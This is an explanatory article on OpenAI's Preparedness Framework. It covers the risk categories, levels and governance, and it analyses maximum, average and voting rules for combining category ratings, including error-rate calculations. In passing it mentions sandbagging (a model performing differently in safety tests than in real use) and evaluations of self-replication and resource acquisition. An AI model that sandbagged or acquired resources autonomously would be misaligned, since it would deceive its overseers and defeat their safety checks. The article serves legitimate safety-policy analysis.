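# Rating Frontier AI Models by Their Highest Risk Category

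## How OpenAI's first framework graded dangerous capabilities

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses a policy called the Preparedness Framework to grade its most advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and ties safeguards to the grades. It published the first version, labeled a beta, on December 18, 2023. Under that version, OpenAI graded each model as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories of danger, and a high enough grade in one category could determine how the company handled the whole model.

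### Frontier models and tests for danger

The policy covers frontier models, a loose term for the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* uses the term only for models that go beyond the most advanced existing ones. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as one that is close to or above the average capability of the best existing models and also differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. The second condition matters because researchers understand new kinds of models less well. Developers may also train a general-purpose system and find afterward that it has skills in deception or weapons design that nobody was trying to produce.

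A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do a particular harmful thing, or help a person do it. Shevlane and colleagues use separate "alignment evaluations" to test whether the model would be inclined to do harm. OpenAI ran early dangerous-capability tests on GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023) reports that outside testers put questions about weapons to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. In some cases GPT-4 cut the research time by several hours with no loss of accuracy, though OpenAI concluded that access to the model was not enough on its own to let someone acquire such a weapon. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources, and found them ineffective at it. OpenAI had not yet published a scale for grading such findings.

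OpenAI could report the results in a system card, the document it publishes with a new system to explain what shapes the system's behavior, especially where that bears on responsible use. By October 2023, the company had already issued cards for GPT-4, GPT-4's ability to read images, and two versions of its image generator, DALL-E.

### Why developers began writing such policies in 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, made voluntary promises to the US government. According to the White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they would test their systems before release for risks such as biological and cyber threats, protect unreleased models from theft, and report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), a fuller text, added that these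 reports would cover evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The July fact sheet does not specify any test result that would require a company to hold a model back.

ARC Evals (now METR), which had tested GPT-4 for self-replication, proposed a way to fill that gap. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposes that a developer state in advance what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would stop deploying or scaling up until the protections improve. METR thought this should appeal to people who disagreed about the danger, because development would halt only if frightening capabilities appeared. METR acknowledged that this depends on good tests, that the science was very new, and that it was not certain anyone could build tests that caught early warnings without constantly raising false alarms. It also expected voluntary commitments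 to fall short and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

Anthropic published the first such policy that same September, with a ladder of "AI Safety Levels" loosely modeled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Then the British government, preparing for a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. According to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, it hoped the policies would specify which risks a company would monitor, whom it would notify, and at what level of danger it would slow down or pause. OpenAI replied in late October, announcing a forthcoming Preparedness Framework. The company said it avoided METR's term "responsible scaling" because better algorithms can sharply raise a model's capability without much increase in scale.

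Aleksander Mądry, who led OpenAI's new Preparedness team, explained the motive for the framework to a Senate forum on December 6, 2023. He wanted to move the debate about catastrophe beyond "hypothetical scenarios to measurements and data-driven predictions" (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*). OpenAI published the beta framework twelve days later. Such policies have since become common, and twelve companies have one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

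### Four categories and four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) deals only with catastrophic risk, which the company defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. Biased answers and ordinary factual errors fall outside it. OpenAI looked for the smallest set of "tripwires" that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would have to cross, and settled on four:

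- Cybersecurity covers the use of a model to break into or disrupt computer systems.
- CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and covers help in creating them.
- Persuasion covers changing what people believe or getting them to act on it. OpenAI put its tests of deception and social engineering here.
- Model autonomy covers acting without close human direction, including self-replication and AI research.

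A Low rating generally means that the danger is not yet significant. A model rated Low in CBRN is about as useful to a weapon-maker as a textbook or a search engine. Critical is the highest rating. A model is rated Critical in persuasion, for example, if it can convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. It is rated Critical in autonomy if it can survive and replicate in the wild with minimal instruction, or do AI research entirely by itself.

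The boundary between the two middle levels had the most practical weight, because it decided whether OpenAI could release a model. (An exploit, in the first row, is a working method of using a software flaw to attack a system.)

| Category | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by saving more than a factor of two in time | Finds and develops high-value exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed strategy |
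| CBRN | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or gives anyone with basic training in a relevant field meaningful help in creating a threat |
| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing or conversation, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper | Matches a person or force able to change opinion across a whole country |
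| Model autonomy | Chains varied actions together and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks on a small, self-contained project | Completes open-ended, novel machine-learning work that would be a significant step toward a model improving itself |

The four scales measure different things. In CBRN, the level depends largely on who gains from the model: experts at Medium, someone who has taken an introductory biology course at High, and anyone at all at Critical. In cybersecurity and autonomy, it depends more on how much the model can do alone, and in persuasion, on how the model compares with a series of human persuaders. OpenAI gave a reason for each threshold but no common unit, such as expected deaths, that would make a High in one category equal to a High in another.

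Some of the thresholds are also vague. OpenAI did not define "country-wide change agent," its phrase for High in persuasion, or say how much better help has to be to count as "meaningfully improved." It openly called its thresholds from Medium up to Critical speculative. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, welcomed the approach but expressed hope that OpenAI would lower the thresholds in the finished version. Someone might want this because, in the CBRN row, a model that gave experts real help in making a known weapon would be rated Medium, and OpenAI could still release it. OpenAI reasoned that the risk stays limited because such experts already have the expertise, as well as a reputation.

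OpenAI thought four categories were too few, so it reserved a fifth for "unknown unknowns" and ran a public contest for ideas, with $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best entries. One winner described how to set off a financial crisis in a strategically important country, and another how to tamper with a patient's medication dose. But about 70% of the entrants pointed to persuasion, which OpenAI was already tracking.

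### Levels before and after safeguards

OpenAI gave each category a pre-mitigation level, which describes the model before safeguards are applied, and a post-mitigation level, which describes it afterward. OpenAI's mitigations include training a model to refuse harmful requests, removing material from its training data, and limiting access to trusted users.

To set the pre-mitigation level, OpenAI planned to look for the worst case it knew how to produce. Its staff would write prompts to draw out the dangerous skill, and would also fine-tune (further train) versions of the model for the misuse being tested, without safeguards. They would repeat the tests whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. They would then run the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place, again looking for the worst case.

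OpenAI included a made-up scorecard as an example. The model on it rates Low for cybersecurity and CBRN both before and after mitigation. For persuasion and autonomy, it rates Medium before mitigation and Low after. One sample autonomy test has the model try to buy server space. It succeeds with a lot of supporting software but fails after mitigation. A sample CBRN test compares biologists using a search engine with biologists using both a search engine and GPT, to see whether the second group writes better instructions for producing a dangerous agent. Because every result on the scorecard is a placeholder, the beta showed the kinds of tests OpenAI had in mind but not the scores that would move a model from one level to the next.

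### What a level set in motion

OpenAI attached three consequences to the levels and called them safety baselines.

OpenAI had to harden its defenses against theft if a model's pre-mitigation level, its risk before safeguards, reached High in any category or was forecast to. Possible measures included limiting access to a short list of named people and running the model only in restricted environments. Basing security on the pre-mitigation level makes sense because someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run it without OpenAI's monitoring and can try to strip out the refusals.

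OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation level was Medium or below. It defined deployment as release "for external impact," so by that wording the limit applied to use outside the company. OpenAI also noted that restricting a model to trusted parties might count as an effective mitigation, which means the post-mitigation level could reflect who was allowed to use the model as well as what the model would do for them.

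The limit for further development was looser, allowing models rated High or below after mitigation. OpenAI exempted work that made a model safer. For any model rated Critical before mitigation, it also required dependable evidence that the model would not start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

If a model tests at High in cybersecurity before safeguards, OpenAI must tighten security around it, however well the safeguards work. The company may release the model only if safeguards bring the level down to Medium, but it may continue developing the model even if they don't. OpenAI would have to stop work on the model's capabilities only if it remained at Critical after mitigation.

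### Who decided

The Preparedness team ran the tests, kept the scorecard and wrote a monthly report. The report went to OpenAI's leadership and board and to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal body with members from across the company. The SAG weighed the evidence and recommended what to do. Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive named, made the decision. The board could reverse that decision and was to receive the documents without having to ask.

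In one of OpenAI's two worked examples, the team rates a newly trained model High in persuasion. The SAG's chair accepts the evidence, so the model can't be released and must be secured against likely thieves, in this case foreign disinformation groups. The team and the SAG agree on mitigations, leadership approves them, and the board lets the decision stand. The model later tests at Medium with its safeguards on, an outside audit confirms the result, and OpenAI releases the model. In the other example, the risk is a forecast. Someone discovers a much better way of prompting, and new projections put the next model at Critical in cybersecurity within six months. The team asks to fast-track the case, and further training waits until OpenAI has mitigations that will keep the model at High.

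The process concentrated power in the chief executive. Leadership appointed the SAG's members and chair in consultation with the board, and OpenAI stated that leadership could make decisions without the SAG's participation. The board was the main check, but its effectiveness depended on directors being willing to overrule the chief executive. A month earlier, OpenAI had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) presented the framework partly as an attempt to improve the company's governance after that episode.

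OpenAI also promised safety drills at least once a year and audits by qualified outsiders, at intervals the SAG would set or when leadership or the board asked. Its worked examples make the audits conditional on finding "qualified and effective auditors." Axios reported that the team responsible for the testing had four people when the framework came out, including Mądry, who expected to expand it to between 15 and 20.

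## What the highest-category rule says

Under the beta framework, a model has eight grades, one before safeguards and one after for each of the four categories. Axios called this a matrix approach in its report on the launch. Two rules can turn the matrix into a decision about the whole model. People often treat them as one rule because they usually lead to the same decision under the beta.

The highest-category rule produces a label: the model's overall rating equals the highest level it has in any category. If L₁ to L₄ are its levels in the four categories, then

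overall rating = max(L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄).

A model with one Medium and three Lows is rated Medium overall, and so is a model with three Mediums and one Low, such as OpenAI's o3-mini. The overall rating doesn't depend on how many categories share the top level, and a rise in a lower category doesn't change it until that category passes the highest one.

Under the any-one trigger, the developer sets a cut-off for each category and attaches a response to it. The response starts as soon as one category reaches its cut-off, so the model doesn't need an overall rating. Similarly, smoke in one room can set off a building's fire alarm without anyone working out a smoke level for the whole building.

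### When the two rules agree

Suppose every category has the same cut-off, High, and the same response, halting release. The overall rating is the highest of the four category levels, so it reaches High exactly when at least one category does. The overall rating is therefore enough to decide whether to halt release.

The beta comes close to this because its limits on security, release and further development use the same cut-offs in all four categories. Fortune (2025) could therefore write that OpenAI had promised not to release any model presenting more than a "medium risk," as if the risk level belonged to the model as a whole. This shorthand is accurate for release as long as the rating uses the levels after safeguards.

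The label is less useful for deciding what the response should contain. A security team that knew only that a model was rated High overall would know to act, but not whom to guard against. The likely thieves of a model rated High in CBRN differ from the disinformation groups in the beta's persuasion example.

### When they differ

The two rules give different results once the response depends on the category, as it does in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy. It tracks three categories, and the safeguards it lists for a High level differ by category. Some protect against people who misuse the model, and others against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm on its own.

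| Category at High | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse, before outside release | Safeguards against misalignment, before large-scale internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

OpenAI also requires any system that reaches High to have sufficient safeguards before deployment. But three models with one High each, in three different categories, would each require different work. The highest-category rule would give all three the same rating. A company that had only the rating would have to either apply every safeguard to every such model or check which category had caused the rating.

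In all three categories, the main response to a Critical rating is that OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI could therefore order the halt based on the overall rating alone.

The second version keeps the any-one trigger and has no overall rating. OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, explains that the old scorecard has become a "Capabilities Report" on whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also reviews a risk tier for each category and sets none for the model as a whole. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework again. OpenAI still announces levels by category, and in *Path to Astra*, published that September,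 it rated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity.

The label also depends on ratings being comparable across categories. If one model is High overall because of persuasion and another because of CBRN, the shared rating suggests that they are about equally dangerous, but OpenAI gave no common unit that would support this. The any-one trigger compares each category only with its own cut-off, so it works even if a High in persuasion is much less serious than a High in CBRN.

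### Where the rule comes from

OpenAI's best-known statement of the highest-category rule is in its *GPT‑4o System Card*, published in August 2024. The Safety Advisory Group had recommended rating GPT-4o borderline Medium in persuasion and Low in the other three categories. OpenAI wrote that, according to the Preparedness Framework, a model's overall risk is "determined by the highest risk across all categories," and it rated GPT-4o Medium. The research-paper version (2024), which has the same title, includes the same sentence.

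The published beta has no such sentence, but any one category can trigger its commitments. Those on security and release apply to High risk "in any of the considered categories," and the one on further development applies to Critical risk "along any risk category." OpenAI explained that its commitments take effect when any category becomes more severe, "rather than only when they all increase together." It was evidently contrasting this with a rule that requires all four categories to rise, and it does not discuss averages there.

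The sample scorecard has no overall rating either. Its five rows cover the four risk categories and unknown unknowns. If OpenAI had applied the highest-category rule, this made-up model would have been rated Medium before safeguards and Low afterward.

The beta's use of the word "overall" may have caused some of the confusion. At the top of the post-mitigation column, OpenAI instructs staff to determine the "overall risk level after mitigations are in place." Staff fill in that column one category at a time, so "overall" there seems to mean "once the safeguards have had their effect." The limit on further development is more ambiguous, because it refers to the "overall post-mitigation risk," which could mean a single rating for the model. But in its example of that limit, OpenAI asks for High or below "in cybersecurity," which fits the category-by-category reading better.

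The GPT-4o card attributes to the framework a rule that the published text only implies. This is reasonable for decisions, because the beta's uniform cut-offs make the label and the trigger equivalent. OpenAI called the framework a living document and may have adopted the labeling convention internally after December 2023.

In the card, OpenAI based GPT-4o's overall rating on its risk levels before mitigation, whereas the beta's release limit applies to levels after mitigation. The difference didn't matter for GPT-4o, which was Medium without safeguards and so already within the limit. But if safeguards lowered a model from High to Medium, the card's method would still rate it High overall, even though the beta would permit its release.

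OpenAI also used the higher result within the persuasion category. It rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk Medium because the model's text crossed marginally into Medium, although its voice stayed at Low.

### Averages and votes

An averaged score converts the levels to numbers and takes their mean. With Low as 1, Medium as 2, High as 3 and Critical as 4, a model with three Mediums and one Low scores (2 + 2 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 1.75, and a model with three Lows and one Critical scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 4) / 4 = 1.75. The highest-category rule rates the first model Medium and the second Critical, two levels apart.

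Someone might answer that 4 is too small a number for Critical. But the levels come with an order and no distances, so any rising set of numbers is as faithful to them as any other. The choice changes the result:

| Numbers for Low, Medium, High, Critical | Average of three Mediums and one Low | Average of three Lows and one Critical |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
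| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

The two models tie in the first row. The model with a Critical level looks more dangerous in the second row and safer in the third, though neither model has changed. The highest-category rule gives the models ratings of Medium and Critical in every row, because finding a maximum requires only the order of the levels.

The averages tie when the gap between Low and Critical is exactly three times the gap between Low and Medium. If the Low-to-Critical gap is wider than that, one Critical outweighs three Mediums, and if it is narrower, the reverse is true. Choosing the numbers therefore decides how many Mediums a Critical is worth, and the beta offers no basis for that choice.

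An average would also make a weak trigger. Under the 1-to-4 coding, a developer might halt release when the average reaches 3, the number for High. A model rated Critical in one category would then need another 8 points from the other three, such as two Highs and a Medium, before the developer halted its release.

A vote avoids the coding problem. In a k-of-n vote, the response starts when at least k of the n categories reach the cut-off. The any-one trigger is a one-of-four vote, and the rule that OpenAI rejected, waiting for all the categories to rise together, is four-of-four. A two-of-four vote lies between them and is equivalent to ranking the model's levels from highest to lowest and checking the second one. With the cut-off at High, a model with one Critical and three Lows would not trigger a response. OpenAI's two worked examples in the beta each depend on a single category, so a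 two-of-four vote would have triggered a response in either one only if a second category had also reached the cut-off.

### How often each rule would be wrong

OpenAI has to infer each category's level from tests, which are sometimes wrong. A test can indicate that a category has crossed its cut-off when it hasn't (a false crossing), or miss a real crossing. These errors affect the any-one trigger and the two-of-four vote very differently.

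Suppose that each of the four categories has a 5% chance of a false crossing, and that the errors are independent. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI's tests.) If the model has not really crossed in any category, the chance that all four tests correctly show this is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. The any-one trigger fires wrongly the other 18.5% of the time. The two-of-four vote fires wrongly if there are at least two false crossings, which has a 1.4% chance of happening.

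Now suppose that the model has crossed in one category, and that the tests detect a real crossing 80% of the time. The any-one trigger fails to fire only if the tests miss the real crossing and produce no false crossing in the other three categories. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.95³, or about 17%, so the trigger fires about 83% of the time. The two-of-four vote fires about 12% of the time, because it usually requires the tests to detect the real crossing and also produce a false one in another category.

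| What is true of the model | Any-one trigger fires | Two-of-four vote fires |
|---|---|---|
| No category has crossed | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| One category has crossed | 83% | 12% |
| Two categories have crossed | 96% | 67% |

The vote does much better in the last row because it doesn't need a false crossing to work there. Voting is a reasonable way to combine several tests of the same thing, but when each test covers a different danger, a two-of-four vote will nearly always miss a model that is dangerous in only one way.

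About 3 of the 83 percentage points in the middle row come from cases where the tests miss the real crossing but, by luck, a false crossing in another category sets off the trigger. In those cases, the company would at least halt the release under the beta, but under the second version it might build safeguards for the wrong category.

The any-one trigger's false alarms could also outnumber its correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 models had really crossed the threshold in one category and the other 900 in none, the any-one trigger would fire on about 83 of the 100 and 167 of the 900, so two out of three alarms would be false. The two-of-four vote would produce only about 13 false alarms, but it would miss 88 of the 100 dangerous models. Which rule is worse depends on how much harm an unnecessary delay does compared with a missed danger.

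The chance that the any-one trigger fires wrongly also rises with the number of categories. It would be 14% with three categories, as in OpenAI's second version, and 40% with ten. To keep it at 5% with four categories, OpenAI would have to cut the chance of a false crossing in each category to about 1.3%. Requiring stronger evidence before declaring a crossing would help, but the company would then miss more real crossings.

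### When the errors have a common cause

Errors in the four categories are probably not independent, since the same company tests the same model in every category, often with similar methods. Suppose half of each category's false crossings come from a single fault that affects all four tests, such as a scoring error that inflates every result. The any-one trigger would then fire wrongly about 12% of the time instead of 18.5%, because more of the false crossings would occur in the same models. The two-of-four vote would fire wrongly 2.9% of the time instead of 1.4%. If every false crossing had the same cause, both rules would fire wrongly 5% of the time.

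Missed crossings can also share a cause. In its second framework, OpenAI treats the result of any one-time effort to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, since people may later find better prompts or supporting software. If testers fail to find a good technique, they may underestimate the model in several categories. OpenAI also watches for sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in safety tests than it would in real use. It plans to respond by finding a testing method that overcomes the problem or by assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities.

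Shared misses weaken the any-one trigger most when a model has crossed in more than one category. If there are two real crossings and errors are independent, the tests miss both 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the same cause hides both, they miss both 20% of the time, and the trigger's success rate falls from 96% to about 82%. The two-of-four vote's success rate instead rises from 67% to 80%, because tests that catch one crossing now catch the other too.

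Correlation doesn't help the vote when only one crossing is real, because the second vote must then come from a false crossing. If false crossings in the other three categories always occur together, they supply that second vote less often, and the vote's success rate drops from 12% to 5%. The any-one trigger's success rate drops only from 83% to 81%.

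## The argument for letting the worst category decide

OpenAI's stated reason for acting on a single category was that dangerous capabilities may improve at different speeds. That is a good reason not to wait for all four categories to rise together. But a developer could accept it and still use an average or a two-of-four vote. The full argument for the highest-category rule needs five premises, and OpenAI stated only the first:

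1. Capabilities in different areas do not rise together.
2. Safety in one area does not offset danger in another.
3. Levels are ranks, not quantities, so averaging them is unsound.
4. Missing a real danger costs more than raising a false alarm.
5. Each level means roughly the same severity in every category.

The any-one trigger can do without the premise about equal severity, which is also the hardest of the five to defend.

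### Uneven progress

OpenAI wrote in the beta that improvements in different domains "do not necessarily occur at the same rate," and that acting on any one category "ensures we err on the side of safety." It also noted that fine-tuning can bring out a model's abilities in one category. Capabilities can therefore diverge even if ordinary training raises them all together. Someone who stole a model, for example, could train it further in biology without improving its hacking skills.

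General-purpose training tends to improve many skills at once, and OpenAI acknowledged that its categories are "not necessarily independent." If capabilities rose together and the four cut-offs were equally demanding, every category would reach its cut-off at about the same time, and the choice of rule would hardly matter as long as the tests were perfect. Imperfect tests might still rate a model High in cybersecurity and Low in the other three categories, but the High would probably be a mistake, because the other results would also be evidence about cybersecurity. A vote would then work better than acting on the worst result.

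OpenAI's early ratings were uneven. GPT-4o reached Medium only in persuasion, and o3-mini reached it in three of the four categories. This may not mean that the models improved faster in some categories than in others. A model that improved equally fast at everything would still reach the easiest threshold first, and writing as persuasively as a typical op-ed may be easier than giving weapons experts meaningful help. But even that model would reach the thresholds at different times, so if each threshold marks a real danger, a developer that waits for the other categories will respond late to the first one.

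The claim that the any-one trigger errs on the side of safety is true in a limited sense. With the same tests and cut-offs, it can't fire later than a vote, or later than an average that has to reach the same level, because an average never exceeds the maximum. But it doesn't protect against a danger outside the four categories, or one spread over several categories that all stay below their cut-offs.

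### Whether low levels can offset a high one

Statisticians face a similar question when they build composite indices, which combine several measures into a single score for something like a region's well-being. They call the issue compensability. An index is fully compensatory if a good result on one measure can make up for a bad result on another, and non-compensatory if it can't. Mazziotta and Pareto (2020) leave the choice open and calculate a range of scores for each Italian region by varying how much compensation the index allows.

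An average of danger levels is fully compensatory, while the highest-category rule is non-compensatory. Mazziotta and Pareto describe the geometric mean, which multiplies the n values together and takes the nth root, as a classic compromise, but it works poorly for danger levels. With Low as 1 and Critical as 4, a model with three Lows and one Critical scores the fourth root of 1 × 1 × 1 × 4, or 1.41. A model with three Mediums and one Low scores 1.68. Their ordinary averages are tied at 1.75, so the geometric mean makes the model with the Critical level look like the safer of the two. A geometric mean lowers the score of uneven results, which is useful in a well-being index, where a low score is bad, but here a low score is good. If the scale measured safety instead, from 4 for Low down to 1 for Critical, the model with the Critical level would score 2.83 and the other 3.22, which is a more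 sensible order.

The argument against letting low-risk categories offset high-risk ones is that a low risk in one category doesn't reduce the danger from another. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims are no better off if the model is bad at persuading people.

Autonomy is a partial exception. OpenAI wrote that autonomy lets people misuse a model on a large scale and adapt to attempts to stop them, so a model with little autonomy may do less damage with its other skills. But OpenAI had already built some of this effect into the other categories. A model reaches High in cybersecurity only if it can work without human intervention, and one way to reach Critical in CBRN is to complete the whole production process with no human involved. Weak autonomy therefore tends to lower those ratings already. Averaging the categories would count it a second time, and would also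 lower the overall rating of a model that is weak at persuasion, which may have no bearing on the danger.

### Ranks and averages

The ranking of two models by their average risk level can depend entirely on the numbers assigned to Low, Medium, High and Critical. Risk matrices, the tables many organizations use to turn likelihood and severity ratings into a priority, have the same problem. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems with them, including arithmetic on ratings that are only ranks.

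Composite indices average unlike things, but their builders usually start from measurements. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) advises them to "avoid adding up apples and oranges" and describes nine ways to put indicators with different units on a common scale first. A statistician can rescale income and life expectancy because both are numbers with a known spread across countries. OpenAI's levels come with written descriptions instead of measurements, so they can't be rescaled this way.

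Teachers average letter grades, which works tolerably well if the steps between grades are about equal, but OpenAI gave no reason to think the steps between its risk levels are. The argument about ranks rules out averages but not the median, because the median, like the highest-category rule, needs only the order of the levels. The median of three Lows and one Critical is Low. Rejecting that result requires the argument about compensation, which is that three Lows don't offset a Critical.

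Ranks also lose a lot of information, and taking only the highest one loses more. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls range compression. Range compression applies to the beta too, but the 10% figure doesn't, because the beta's levels grade capability and don't combine likelihood with severity. A model that makes attackers three times faster and one that makes them fifty times faster could both be rated Medium in cybersecurity if neither can complete the work without human help.

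Combining the category ratings into one loses further information. Four levels in four categories allow 256 combinations, of which the highest-category rule rates 1 Low, 15 Medium, 65 High and 175 Critical. The combinations aren't equally likely, but models with many different sets of category ratings can end up with the same label.

Krisper proposes replacing risk matrices with fully quantitative methods. For AI models, that would mean estimating the expected harm in each category, but OpenAI considered even its verbal thresholds speculative. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a long review of the beta, makes the more modest proposal of a numerical scale for persuasion, on which a model might score 2.6. This would show how close a model is to the next level, but not whether a 2.6 in persuasion is as bad as a 2.6 in CBRN.

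### The price of false alarms

The choice between the any-one trigger and the two-of-four vote depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to raise a false alarm. In the earlier illustration, with 1,000 models of which 100 had crossed a threshold in one category, the any-one trigger caught about 71 more dangerous models than the two-of-four vote and raised about 154 more false alarms. It is therefore the better rule if missing a dangerous model does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a false alarm (154 / 71).

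That ratio rises quickly when dangerous models are rare. With the same error rates, and with p as the share of models that have crossed a threshold, the break-even point is

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = 0.24 × (1 − p) / p.

A miss has to be about 24 times as bad as a false alarm if one model in a hundred is dangerous, and about 240 times as bad if one in a thousand is.

A catastrophe, by OpenAI's definition, can mean hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but most missed crossings won't lead to one. Suppose a miss has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $200 billion in damage, for an expected cost of $200 million. If one model in a hundred is dangerous, the any-one trigger is worth using only if each false alarm costs less than about $8 million. Delaying a major model could easily cost more than that. If the chance of catastrophe is instead 1 in 100, the limit rises to about $84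 million. These figures are made up, but they show that deciding whether to use the trigger requires an estimate of how likely the worst case is, as well as how large.

A false alarm does less harm if the response to it is mild. OpenAI asked the Safety Advisory Group to recommend mitigations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" and treated a pause as a last resort. It also said it kept the categories separate partly because safeguards designed for one danger reduce the need for broader action. Spending a few weeks improving a filter for biology questions is much less disruptive than keeping a model off the market.

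Targeted safeguards still have drawbacks, including some for safety, because a model that finds software flaws is useful to the people who repair them. The reviewer considered a hypothetical model that would let many people of ordinary skill carry out valuable exploits, and noted that defenders would have it too. The reviewer thought releasing it would at least require caution, because attackers shouldn't get such a tool at the same time as the defenders of key systems. Giving defenders access first would preserve much of the benefit, and the beta allows restricted access as a mitigation.

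Frequent false alarms can also lead the staff who investigate them to take later alarms less seriously. Two out of three alarms in the illustration were false. If staff dismissed one genuine alarm in four, the trigger's practical success rate would fall from 83% to about 62%, and the rule would lose some of the sensitivity that was the reason for choosing it.

The company may also change the rule's inputs. Under the beta, any team could argue for changing the framework, but leadership made the decision, and leadership also has to answer for delays. When a single category can block a release, raising one threshold or removing one category can unblock it, so the categories that block releases most often will come under the most pressure. An averaged score would put less pressure on any one category, because no category could decide the result alone.

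Some of these changes would be improvements. OpenAI expected to refine its thresholds, and a threshold that keeps producing false alarms should change. Outsiders can tell whether a change is a correction or a concession to pressure only if the company publishes its evidence that the old threshold didn't mark a serious danger. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, but that alone doesn't show that this kind of pressure was the reason. A company can also leave its thresholds in place and train its models to pass the tests. The reviewer warned that requirements lose their value once people treat them as boxes to check.

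If a miss is worse than a false alarm, the same reasoning should apply to the people making the decision. The reviewer pointed out that the beta treats decisions to proceed and decisions to halt symmetrically. The reviewer would instead have given the Preparedness team, the Safety Advisory Group, leadership and the board each a veto over risky steps, and drew a comparison with the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers could advise against but couldn't stop. Like letting the worst category decide, giving each group a veto would catch more dangers but also cause more unnecessary delays.

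### Does High mean the same thing in every category?

The highest-category rule treats a High in persuasion and a High in CBRN as interchangeable. But OpenAI's reasons for its thresholds describe quite different harms:

| Category | Why High matters | Why Critical matters |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Removes an obstacle for attackers of many skill levels and greatly speeds up professional attacks | One actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems |
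| CBRN | Lets many more people create a threat; a weak new threat is also an early sign of catastrophic ones | A new agent could cause millions of deaths |
| Persuasion | Could dramatically affect elections | Would be a powerful weapon for controlling nations and extracting secrets |
| Model autonomy | Speeds up AI research, though the gains may be limited | The model could be very hard to control, or could set off runaway improvement in AI |

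A High rating for persuasion is arguably just as grave. Elections determine who commands armies and runs public health agencies, so a change in a country's politics can eventually cost many lives. OpenAI pointed out that a model can produce persuasive content at almost no cost. No country has experienced politics in which anyone can have the equivalent of thousands of gifted campaigners.

The case against it seems stronger. Political persuasion causes mass harm only through a long chain of other people's decisions, and rivals can use the same model to argue the other side. Voters can sometimes reverse a bad result at the next election. A new pathogen can spread without anyone's agreement, and nobody can reverse the deaths it causes. OpenAI also singled out CBRN, the only one of the four High thresholds it described as requiring "drastic action."

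The overall rating can still put models in the right order if some Highs are worse than others, as long as every High is worse than every Medium. The difficult comparison is between High persuasion and *Medium* CBRN, which covers real help for experts making a known weapon. Someone who doubts OpenAI's view that such help adds only limited risk might well think it worse to help a trained biologist spread a known disease than to give a political party a brilliant speechwriter. If they are right, the rule gets the order wrong, and under the beta OpenAI could release the more dangerous model but would have to hold back the other.

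The reviewer's judgments suggest that the same level doesn't represent equal risk in every category. The reviewer approved of using a model's highest category risk as its overall risk level, yet wanted to halt development at High in autonomy, where the beta allows development to continue until a model reaches Critical. In CBRN, the reviewer saw little difference between High and Critical, since billions of people could probably learn the relevant parts of an introductory biology course within six months with a model's help. The reviewer found the description of High in persuasion too vague to judge. These are one person's views. OpenAI could have tested whether the levels are comparable more systematically by describing pairs of models, each just over a threshold in a different category, and asking experts which would be worse to release, but the beta includes no such comparison.

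### What one badly placed threshold does

If OpenAI sets the threshold for one category too low, that category can fix the overall rating by itself. Suppose that the line for High persuasion is so low that every new model crosses it:

| Levels in cybersecurity, CBRN and autonomy | Persuasion with a sound threshold | Overall | Persuasion with the low threshold | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, Low, Low | Low | Low | High | High |
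| Medium, Medium, Low | Low | Medium | High | High |
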